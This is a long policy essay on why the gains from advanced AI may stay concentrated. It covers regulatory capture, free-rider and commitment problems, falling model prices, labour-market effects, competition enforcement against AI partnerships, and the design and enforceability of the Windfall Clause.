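# Why the Benefits of Advanced AI Might Not Be Widely Shared: Incumbent Capture, Coordination Failure and Weak Enforcement

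## What sharing AI's benefits means and how it can fail

AI benefit sharing is the deliberate effort to extend the gains from artificial intelligence to more people by sharing resources, access to AI systems, or money. Advanced AI could make the world much richer and healthier. But a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and nothing guarantees that the gains will reach many people beyond their owners and paying customers. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, shows that people who otherwise disagree want governments and companies to act. The United Nations' advisory body on AI sees sharing as a way to help poor countries develop, while Trump administration officials have stressed that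 American AI abroad counters the influence of rivals. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made "broadly distributed benefits" the first principle of its charter in 2018.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two inventions that saved lives. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, hiding them in medical bags and under drapes while they worked. Other doctors adopted a similar tool only after Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, demonstrated his own in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, filed an open patent on Nils Bohlin's three-point seat belt in 1959, so any carmaker could use the design without paying. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they leave open how anyone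 would fulfil that claim. In both examples the owner alone decided who would benefit, which raises the question of what happens when an owner would rather not share, or would share only if others did too.

### What changes hands

Some proposals would share the inputs to AI. The scarcest input is compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. States could jointly fund a pool of compute, as several do for particle physics at the CERN laboratory, and let developers in poorer countries apply for time on it. Those countries could then build their own systems instead of renting someone else's. The pool would do little for a country without engineers, because the inputs are useful mainly in combination.

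Other proposals involve sharing access to finished AI systems, especially frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time. Regional pricing is the simplest example. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month ($240 a year) everywhere, while annual income per person in the poorest group of countries was $1,145 or less. A company could charge less in those countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, and for the same commercial reasons. No leading AI developer had done so when Dennis and colleagues wrote.

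A company can also choose how much access to a model it gives. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), run them and alter them. A restricted release gives a model, or its full abilities, only to approved users. Most customers have a level of access between these two, using the model through an app or a programming interface while it stays on the company's computers.

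Benefits can also be shared as money. Under an international version of the AI Growth Bond, a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay out the dividends across borders. This resembles a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. The Windfall Clause would instead have companies promise in advance to give away extreme profits. Recipients can spend cash on whatever they need most, even if that has nothing to do with AI. A fund that holds AI shares also has the advantage that its value rises with the industry's, and so presumably with the disruption the industry causes.

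### Five objections

Dennis and colleagues raise five objections that apply whatever changes hands:

1. Sharing may be redundant. Markets may spread AI unaided: prices are falling, and by early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2.
2. It may be intractable, because it asks many parties to do costly things. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that.
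3. It may be risky. Wider access can help people who want to build weapons or attack computer systems, and more competitors at the frontier may push all of them to cut corners on testing.
4. Geopolitics may constrain it. States that see AI as a source of power already restrict exports of advanced chips, and they will probably be least willing to share when AI matters most.
5. Powerful states may use it for coercion. A country that has come to run its public services on a foreign model has to listen when the supplier threatens to cut it off.

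These objections do not all hold at once. If markets spread AI so well that sharing is redundant, a supplier will struggle to coerce anyone by withdrawing, since another supplier can step in. "Intractable" also covers several problems that may need different remedies. Companies may keep the gains because they have shaped the rules in their own favour, because each is waiting for the others to pay, or because nobody can enforce their promises.

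### Why a few firms can beat millions of people

An incumbent is a company or state that already holds a leading position and gains from keeping it. Incumbents often need help from the law to keep that position, and a democracy can give it to them even at the expense of most voters. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained this by the size of the groups involved. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $10 each and brings five firms $150 million each. The public loses $1 billion and the firms gain $750 million, so the country as a whole is poorer. But no consumer has reason to spend more than $10 fighting the rule, and most won't take the time to find out that it exists, while each firm has reason to spend up to $150 million to keep it.

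Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone compels them or offers them something extra for joining, even when they agree completely about what they want. On his account, the American Medical Association drew in doctors partly with malpractice defence and medical journals, and its political power was a by-product. Industries have less need of such inducements because their groups are often small. In one directory of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Olson also noted that business as a whole is a large and poorly organised group, so his theory explains how a single industry wins a tariff or a tax loophole but does not show that business wins every national dispute.

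In 1971 another economist, George Stigler, applied this to regulators in *The theory of economic regulation*. He took the point about compact groups from Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), an online publication on economics. His best-known claim is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then enjoys most of the benefit. An industry can ask the state for cash, limits on new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter makers would like to suppress margarine) or fixed prices. Stigler thought that most industries with political power would prefer limits on rivals to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. Railways had an interest in keeping trucks small. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry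 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

This is usually called regulatory capture, which means bending public rules to serve the industry they govern, either by weakening them or by shaping them to keep rivals out. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

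When Stigler tested his theory on licensed occupations such as barbers and dentists, more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant. A later essay in ProMarket lists his words "as a rule" first among five weaknesses of the article. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman holds a softer version of the theory, accepting that regulation can do good on balance and still favour large firms. Drug makers in the United States must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and established companies bear that cost far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

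The softer version seems more useful for AI. A leading AI company's support for a safety law does not by itself prove capture or public spirit. One also has to ask who bears the cost of compliance and whether the rule would be worth having anyway.

### Ten firms and a shared gain

Capture happens when firms act together too well, but the same firms can also fail to act together when all of them would gain from it. The result is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for everyone than one they could have reached together.

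Suppose ten firms that sell AI can each pay $10 million into a joint programme, perhaps one that trains engineers in countries where all ten want customers. Every $10 million paid in creates $30 million in new business, which is split equally among the ten firms, including any that didn't pay. If all of them pay, the programme creates $300 million, and each firm receives $30 million and ends up $20 million ahead. If nobody pays, no firm gains or loses anything. If nine pay and one holds back, the programme creates $270 million and each firm receives $27 million. The nine that paid end up $17 million ahead, while the firm that held back ends up $27 million ahead.

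| Other firms that pay | Net result if this firm pays | Net result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 |

In every row, a firm ends up 7 worse off if it pays than if it holds back. It gives up 10 and gets back 3, its tenth of the 30 it created, while its competitors get the other 27. So each firm does better by holding back, whatever it expects the others to do. Since all ten can work this out, none of them pays and the programme never starts.

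A free rider is a party that enjoys a shared gain without contributing its part. *The Free Rider Problem*, Cullity's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives conditions for free riding that fit the ten firms closely. The conditions are that each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a member gives up more by contributing than it gets back, and one member's choice has little effect on the rest.

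The same numbers illustrate Olson's point about group size. With two firms, each would get back 15 of the 30 that its own payment creates, so each would pay voluntarily. With three, each would break even, and with four or more, each would get back less than it paid, so none would pay. Unequal shares can change this. If one of the ten firms took 40% of the gain, it would get back 12 for its 10 and pay regardless, and the other nine would benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

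The ten firms could sustain cooperation if they faced the choice every year and agreed that if anyone held back, nobody would pay again. Defecting would then bring a firm 27 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperating would bring 20 every year. Any firm that values next year's money at more than about 26% of this year's (7 divided by 27) would do better to cooperate. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, derives a general condition of this kind. He also cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can manage a shared resource when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, and members can monitor one another and apply graduated sanctions. Dasdan is pessimistic about AI, and rates its prospects for coordination below those of successful arms control on most of eight dimensions. The ratings are his own qualitative judgement, and his argument holds only if the real payoffs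 follow the same pattern as the ten firms' table. Even with repetition, the threat to stop paying next year would not deter a firm that expects this year's lead to decide the contest.

The problem is harder when the firms would not gain even if all of them paid. If the 30 goes to farmers in Ethiopia and none of it comes back, each firm loses the 10 it pays, and no agreement among the firms changes that. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) separates problems in which private and common interests mostly align, such as developing a common AI platform, from races, in which they diverge. Much benefit sharing is less promising than either, because one group pays and a different group gains, so someone outside has to make the first group pay.

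### What enforcement takes

Enforcement means detecting a breach of a rule or promise and imposing a penalty that outweighs the gain from it. Each of the ten firms gains 7 by holding back. If they sign a contract that penalizes any firm that fails to pay, it works only when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 7. If detection is certain, a penalty of 8 is enough. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 70, which is more than a firm earns from the whole scheme in three years, at 20 a year. At 1%, it must exceed 700. (This assumes that firms care only about the average result; a smaller penalty would deter a cautious firm.) Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) is the classic economic treatment of detection and penalties.

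Governments cannot always make up for poor detection with larger penalties, even though this would work in theory and cost less than hiring inspectors. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, and few governments would bankrupt a leading national company over a missed contribution. Enforcement is harder across borders. A state can enforce its own laws through its courts, but international commitments often lack a comparable mechanism, so Dennis and colleagues expect recipient countries to be sceptical of promises to share. Nearly everyone benefits from having an inspector, but each would rather the others paid for one. Industries also have a reason to try to capture inspectors.

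### Promises that come due later, and releases that nobody can recall

Better detection does not help when a company breaks a promise openly. The commitment problem is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the company will later profit from breaking it. For example, a company that has earned nothing yet might promise to give away 30 out of any future profit of 100. It pays nothing at the time and wins goodwill from staff, regulators and the public. By the time it earns the 100, years later, it has already had most of the goodwill. Keeping the promise would cost it 30, while breaking it would cause embarrassment equivalent to losing perhaps 5. A careful listener can foresee this and discounts the promise from the start. Even a sincere company meets this doubt, because its current managers cannot prove what their successors will want. To convince anyone, it has to give up the option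 of changing its mind, by signing a contract that a court will enforce or by handing over shares now.

States face the same difficulty. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could renege after recipients have built their plans around its help, which would leave them more dependent than before. Doubt that the leader will share the benefits also harms safety, because it gives countries that are behind a strong reason to keep racing when they might otherwise stop.

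By contrast, nobody can undo an open release. While a model stays on a company's own computers, the company can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or cut off a customer. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them has a complete copy and can share it or remove the safeguards. If the model later turns out to help people make biological weapons, deleting the original will not remove the other copies. Being too cautious is therefore easier to correct than being too open, because a company that has withheld the weights can still publish them later.

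Open release can't be undone, which makes it dangerous but also makes it the most credible way to share AI's benefits. A country that relies on restricted access has to trust its supplier to keep providing it year after year, whereas a country that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the supplier decides, provided it has the compute to run them. A supplier can't guarantee a country lasting use of a model and also keep the power to withdraw that model.

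### Ten cases, three questions

Ten cases show how these mechanisms work in practice. Eight come from AI: the fall in prices, the Windfall Clause, OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits, American proposals for public ownership, company influence on AI law, proposals by AI companies to slow down together, controls on chip exports, and open-weight and restricted models. Because AI's record is short and some of its promises have not come due, the other two come from longer-running attempts to share gains across borders, through a global minimum tax on companies and through agreements on genetic data and vaccines. Together, the ten cases cover every mechanism above and the rival view that markets will spread the benefits. They are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such efforts fail.

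The same three questions apply to each of the ten cases: who must pay or give access, who can make them do it, and what happened. Falling prices are unusual because nobody has to give anything away, so nobody has to be forced to. If falling prices turn out to be enough to share the benefits widely, the other nine cases matter much less.

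## Falling prices and concentrated supply: how far markets spread the benefits

The case for relying on markets to spread AI's benefits starts with its falling price. Summarising work by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) has fallen about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI puts this fall at four times the pace of the fall in DNA sequencing costs and 18 times that of lithium batteries. More than a billion people already use AI. The cheap models are also close behind the best ones. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

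If this continues, a company that overcharges for today's abilities will soon lose its customers to one that sells the same for less, without any need for a treaty or tax. Mobile phones are an encouraging precedent because their benefits spread through ordinary sales of phone service. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the economist Robert Jensen, whose 2007 study followed fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala as phone coverage reached their coast. The fishermen began calling ahead from sea to find the port with the best price. Their profits rose by about 8%, and their customers paid about 4% less for fish.

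### What a 13-fold fall measures

Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score over three years on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest when a score has just become possible, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. They also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

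Someone who has been content with a 75% score since early 2025 has saved almost the whole cost. Buyers who always want the best model have saved far less, because a new leading model usually launches at about the price of the one it beats. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure the whole market this way by matching 21,024 posted prices to an estimate of each model's capability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) did something similar in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* for OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) used fixed scores, as Epoch AI did.

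| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | A benchmark score, at its cheapest | 92% (13-fold) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark score | 80–90% (5- to 10-fold) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Capability, on one marketplace | About 70% |
| Zhu | Capability, across public price lists | About 40% |
| Zhu | The same model from month to month | About 7% |

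These estimates cover different periods and can all be right. Over Zhu's 18 months the average posted price rose slightly, so the entire 40% came from better models arriving at similar prices. Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task fell. The data for that question were thin, though, and Zhu says they cannot test Epoch AI's result.

Some of the fall in prices may also be temporary. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have run large losses with investors' money, so investors may be partly subsidizing the low prices. If they want their money back, prices could rise again.

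How much a buyer gains therefore depends on whether last year's model is good enough. A clinic that needs a leaflet translated gets the full benefit of the lower price, but a small law firm whose opponents use the best model has to keep paying for it too. The OpenRouter data fit this distinction. In programming, a leading model loses half its share of use in nine weeks as customers move to newer ones, while in translation its share does not shrink. Cheap AI seems likely to spread basic services widely and to do much less for people who have to compete with richer users.

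### Who gets the cheaper services

Markets can pass on AI's gains as cheaper or better services, as wages, and as income for company owners. Services reach the most people, but use still rises with income. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the global South. The gap had grown by almost a percentage point in six months.

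Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures in September 2025 that allow a finer comparison. Across countries, 1% more income per person went with about 0.7% more use of Claude per person. At that rate a country ten times as rich uses Claude about five times as much. That is a large gap, though a smaller one than the gap in income, and it gives the market view some support. (It covers only one company's product, which Anthropic did not sell in every country.)

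A lower price per question does little for the two billion people who, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note, have no internet access. A model that runs at home also doesn't help someone who can't afford the machine. Nvidia's top gaming card went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, more than a year's income per person in the poorest group of countries. Phones eventually spread to poor places because networks found it profitable to build masts there and handsets became cheap. AI can use the same masts and handsets, so it may spread faster than phones did once people are online.

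### Wages and the missing white-collar jobs

Workers share in the gains when employers have to compete for them. For this reason, Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment before they think about cash payments. "Tighter job markets give workers options," he wrote in an essay quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

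The same article reports figures suggesting that the opposite is happening in offices. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, compared American white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. If that trend had continued, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million more than the actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

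They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The dates don't help to separate these causes from AI, because in April 2023 rates were high, the boom was over and ChatGPT was five months old. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that office work would have kept growing at its old pace.

The job-posting figures are better evidence that AI is reducing entry-level hiring. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. High interest rates alone would not obviously produce that difference. But software companies adopted AI early and also hired heavily in the pandemic, so the comparison doesn't settle whether AI is the cause. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*,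 reports data showing that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession.

Other workers have done better. According to an earlier Burning Glass analysis described in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026), the unemployment gap between Americans with and without degrees had shrunk, and those without one may have the best job market in years. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson pointed out that employment and wages were still rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate (Kapoor and Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology*).

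So far, the people who seem to be losing out are young and educated, and many of them would have earned good salaries. That may not last. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey forecast for the next decade, projects that more than 70% of the jobs in declining occupations will be in the lower-paid 40% of the workforce, in fields such as office support, retail and transport. About 11 million people may have to change occupation, and only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. The forecast also projects that the economy will create more jobs than automation replaces, with much of the growth in better-paid work. Whether that growth spreads the gains depends on whether displaced workers, such as shop assistants, can move into better-paid occupations, such as nursing.

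The AI companies will not employ many of these people. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put annual revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Both figures are higher than at any other technology company on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

### Ownership

The gains that customers and workers don't receive go to owners, and these gains are the least widely shared. Fortune (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's stock market listing was set to make its average employee worth over $40 million, and at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more. The investment firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion.

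A stock market listing lets the public buy shares, but only after much of the rise in value has happened. Most people also have little to invest. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 58% of American families owned shares, even counting retirement accounts. The richest tenth of households hold the great majority of shares by value. Pension funds spread ownership somewhat more widely in rich countries, but a family in Malawi will almost certainly own no shares.

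Owners can grow rich while prices collapse because the market has grown even faster than prices have fallen. On OpenRouter, a leading model loses 96% of its share of revenue in its first year, but total revenue grows about twelvefold in that time, so the median leading model that is still on sale after a year earns about as much as before. Customers and owners have both been gaining, but we can infer little from falling prices about how they split the gains.

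### Why so few companies supply the best models

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra gave the standard account of this market in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They found that the leading developers compete fiercely, but that their cost structures may reduce their number. Most of the cost of a model comes before the first sale. If training one costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover the money, while a company with 10 million needs $100. One general model can also serve lawyers, programmers and teachers, which makes it hard for a developer that serves only one of those groups to compete. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning that one company's lead would reinforce itself until nobody could catch up. They also worry that companies that own several stages of production could drive out those that own one.

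Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens. Chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, which favours buyers who can pay years ahead. Governments also restrict where the best chips may go.

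Cloud companies, which own the data centres, have used this scarcity to become part-owners of the AI developers that rent them. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer on condition that the developer spends the money on the cloud company's computers. If providing that computing costs the cloud company $2.5 billion, it gets a $4 billion stake for $2.5 billion, while an ordinary investor would have to pay the full $4 billion.

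A few companies lead the market for language models, but their positions are not secure. Menlo Ventures, itself an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Two years earlier, OpenAI had received half. On OpenRouter, the ten best-selling model versions receive 88% of revenue in a typical week, but a leading version loses half of its revenue share within twelve weeks, and newer models from competitors take four fifths of what it loses. Zhang and colleagues caution that OpenRouter attracts customers who find it easy to switch, and large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly.

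This turnover protects customers from any single model, but it doesn't make the industry easy to enter, because a company has to pay for a new model every few months to keep its place. A developer's know-how lasts longer. By the same estimates, the capability that a developer carries into its next models loses 40% to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for an individual model. As a result, a handful of rich companies may compete hard with one another, and few others may be able to join them.

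### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities are the only outside party that can compel companies to do anything in this case, since no company has promised to give anything away. The US Federal Trade Commission used its power to demand documents to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report of January 2025 covered more than $20 billion of investment. The cloud companies had gained shares, rights to revenue and, in some cases, a say in their partners' decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it costly for developers to change supplier, keep chips and engineers from smaller competitors, and give the cloud companies confidential information. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or order any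 changes.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it, so the merger rules did not apply.

The case against Google's search engine went further. The US Justice Department sued in October 2020 over the payments that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts, including those for Google's AI assistant, Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. But he let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for placement, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies,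 but it dropped that demand in March 2025. Google appealed in January 2026.

The European Union's main tool, the Digital Markets Act, sets rules for the largest online platforms but does not list AI models as a separate category. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the Act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Commission moved faster against Meta under ordinary competition law. Meta had announced in October 2025 that it would shut competing AI assistants out of WhatsApp. The Commission opened a case in December, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order access for those assistants while the case continued.

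Almost five years passed between the American complaint against Google and the remedies. A leading AI model loses half of its market share in twelve weeks, so no lawsuit of that length can protect a competitor that depends on a single model. For search, the remedies look late because Google had already been dominant for well over a decade. They may still matter for AI assistants, because the ban on exclusive deals for Gemini arrived before people had settled on one assistant. Control of data centres, phone defaults and long contracts also shifts slowly enough for a court to affect it. The WhatsApp case suggests that an authority can act within months when it asks for access before trying to prove that the company broke the law.

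Even a perfect competition authority would leave a large gap in who benefits from AI. It can lower prices by making companies compete for customers, but it can't make them serve people who have no money to spend.

### Who gains first when organisations change slowly

Slow adoption may hold most people back more than price or a lack of competition. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that advanced AI is transformative and could bring broad benefits, but argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens more than progress in the models will. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier listed the steps between a new ability and its economic effect: someone has to build a product around it, employers have to reorganise work, and the product has to satisfy regulators. A hospital that gets a free diagnostic model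 still has to connect it to its records, train its doctors and decide who is liable for mistakes.

Many heads of AI companies instead expect AI to become capable enough to overcome these obstacles and achieve a century of progress in a few years. The disagreement is about whether AI can do the reorganising itself. In one small test in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Models are improving quickly, which may reduce their mistakes, but a hospital's liability rules are a different kind of obstacle.

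If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the first to gain will be well-run companies that can already change because they have good data, skilled staff and money to spend on a year of disruption. Most of these are in rich countries. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White warn of "productivity without prosperity", in which employers reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move. They draw on economic research showing that technologies of this kind bring broad value only after heavy investment in skills and new ways of working. A poor country's health ministry may be unable to afford that investment even if the model itself costs almost nothing.

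Slow change helps workers by giving them and their governments more time to adjust. Individuals, such as a student with a phone or a self-employed translator, don't need a committee's approval to start using AI, so they could benefit years before the local hospital does. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about attackers, who can do harm with a new model without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

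## The Windfall Clause: a promise to give away extreme profits

Markets pass on some of AI's gains through prices and wages, but the owners keep the rest. The Windfall Clause is a proposal to share part of the owners' gains without a new law. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues suggested in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits become enormous. They chose a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output, which they found no company in history had reached. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall clause*.

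The companies would volunteer. Nobody would force them to sign, but a court could force them to pay later.

### Why the promise has to come early

The proposal depends on companies signing before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall, because the promise costs them least then. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year, which they assumed would continue forever. Using a 10% annual discount rate, they estimated the cost of the promise in 2019 at about $650 million in present value. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year. All amounts are in 2010 dollars.

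Suppose instead that the company has a 20% chance of the same windfall in ten years. The promise would then cost about $340 billion, and few boards would pay that much for goodwill from staff and regulators.

Directors have to act in the company's interest, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the clause to share options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million, and he eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, but granting the options was probably reasonable. Shareholders would also have only about three years from the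 signing to challenge the clause, which could run out long before any large payment.

The companies most likely to earn a windfall have the least reason to sign the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing, if anything, suggests a company does not expect to owe much. They called the project time-sensitive in 2020, and AI companies have grown much larger since.

### What a company would owe

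The 2020 report includes an illustrative table of rates that work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so pre-tax profits of 2% of world output would be $2.4 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | This company's profits in the bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
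| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

The company would give away a little over 10% of its profits. Nearly all of that would come from the half of its profits above the 1% line. A company just below the line would owe less than $11 billion. Because the amount owed rises smoothly, no company would gain by holding its profits down to stay under a threshold.

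In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profits, at about 0.06% of world output, were too small. The 1% bracket raises little money, but it gives the company and the recipient practice while the sums are small. A company that has paid for several years would also find it hard to convince a court that it never meant to be bound.

The table bases donations on profits before income tax, which could cause problems for the most profitable companies. The pseudonymous Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, pointed out that American law usually limits the tax deduction for corporate donations to 10% of income. If a government responded to a windfall by taxing profits at 60%, a company in the clause's 50% bracket could owe more than a dollar in tax and donations for each extra dollar it earned. Larks proposed calculating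 the donation from after-tax profits instead.

### Making the promise bind

The simplest legal device is a contract between the company and a separate body that would receive the money. Courts often refuse to enforce a bare promise of a gift, so the recipient would promise something in return, such as publicising the donations. Even without a return promise, American courts have traditionally been willing to enforce pledges to charities. The contract would cover the company's subsidiaries and, ideally, its parent, so that the company could not avoid paying by moving its profits to an affiliate.

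A company could also promise shares instead of cash, for example by giving the recipient bonds that turn into shares only when a windfall arrives. The recipient would then be a part-owner, and the managers would owe it the same duties as other shareholders. A special class of shares may require a change to the company's charter, the founding document that sets out the rights of each class. Changing a charter usually takes a shareholder vote, which makes this commitment harder to drop than a company policy. But the shareholders who vote would profit from dropping it, so the recipient would need a veto.

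If the company did not pay, the recipient could sue, but members of the public generally could not unless the documents gave them that right. The recipient might also waste the money. Usually only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity over that, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that the recipient's charter name an outside party with the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

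The clause's proponents expect a Delaware court to refuse to let a shareholder block the payments, because doing so would harm an innocent recipient. However, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written as part of a study of English law, argues that courts lack satisfactory remedies if a developer breaks the promise.

### Escaping the bill

O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated several ways a company might avoid paying. It might sell its most valuable AI to a firm that hasn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so the clause would still apply. Heavy spending is harder to police, because a company that puts all its income into new data centres reports little profit and owes little, even as its owners grow richer. The payment could instead depend on the company's stock market value, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders. The drawback is that the company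 might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any drafting would be good enough in a 2020 critique, which O'Keefe posted in 2022 as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Leike imagined a company with annual profits of $11 trillion and argued that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. The drafters, working years earlier, might have $10 million, so the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike found no legal battle with a ratio close to that. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two campaigners over a leaflet and won. The campaigners spent about £30,000 over ten years while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

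Leike said his numbers were made up, and $10 trillion is too high given the 2020 table. At today's world output, a company earning $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. A $2 trillion budget would still be about 200,000 times the drafters' budget.

Paolo Bova, a researcher who models AI races, asked in the comments on Leike's critique who would oppose the company in court. He suggested that if profits were that large, there would probably be other very rich parties, including governments, that could fund the other side. O'Keefe agreed and said this was partly why the critique had not convinced him. He thought the worst design would leave a vast number of individuals to sue, because they would find it hard to organise (the problem Olson described for large groups). He preferred one recipient or a handful, with the company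 paying their legal fees. He would also include conditions that lenders use, such as accounting rules and limits on where a company may be based. His favourite option was to turn the right to the payments into a financial security, so that investors who bought it would have their own money at stake in enforcing it.

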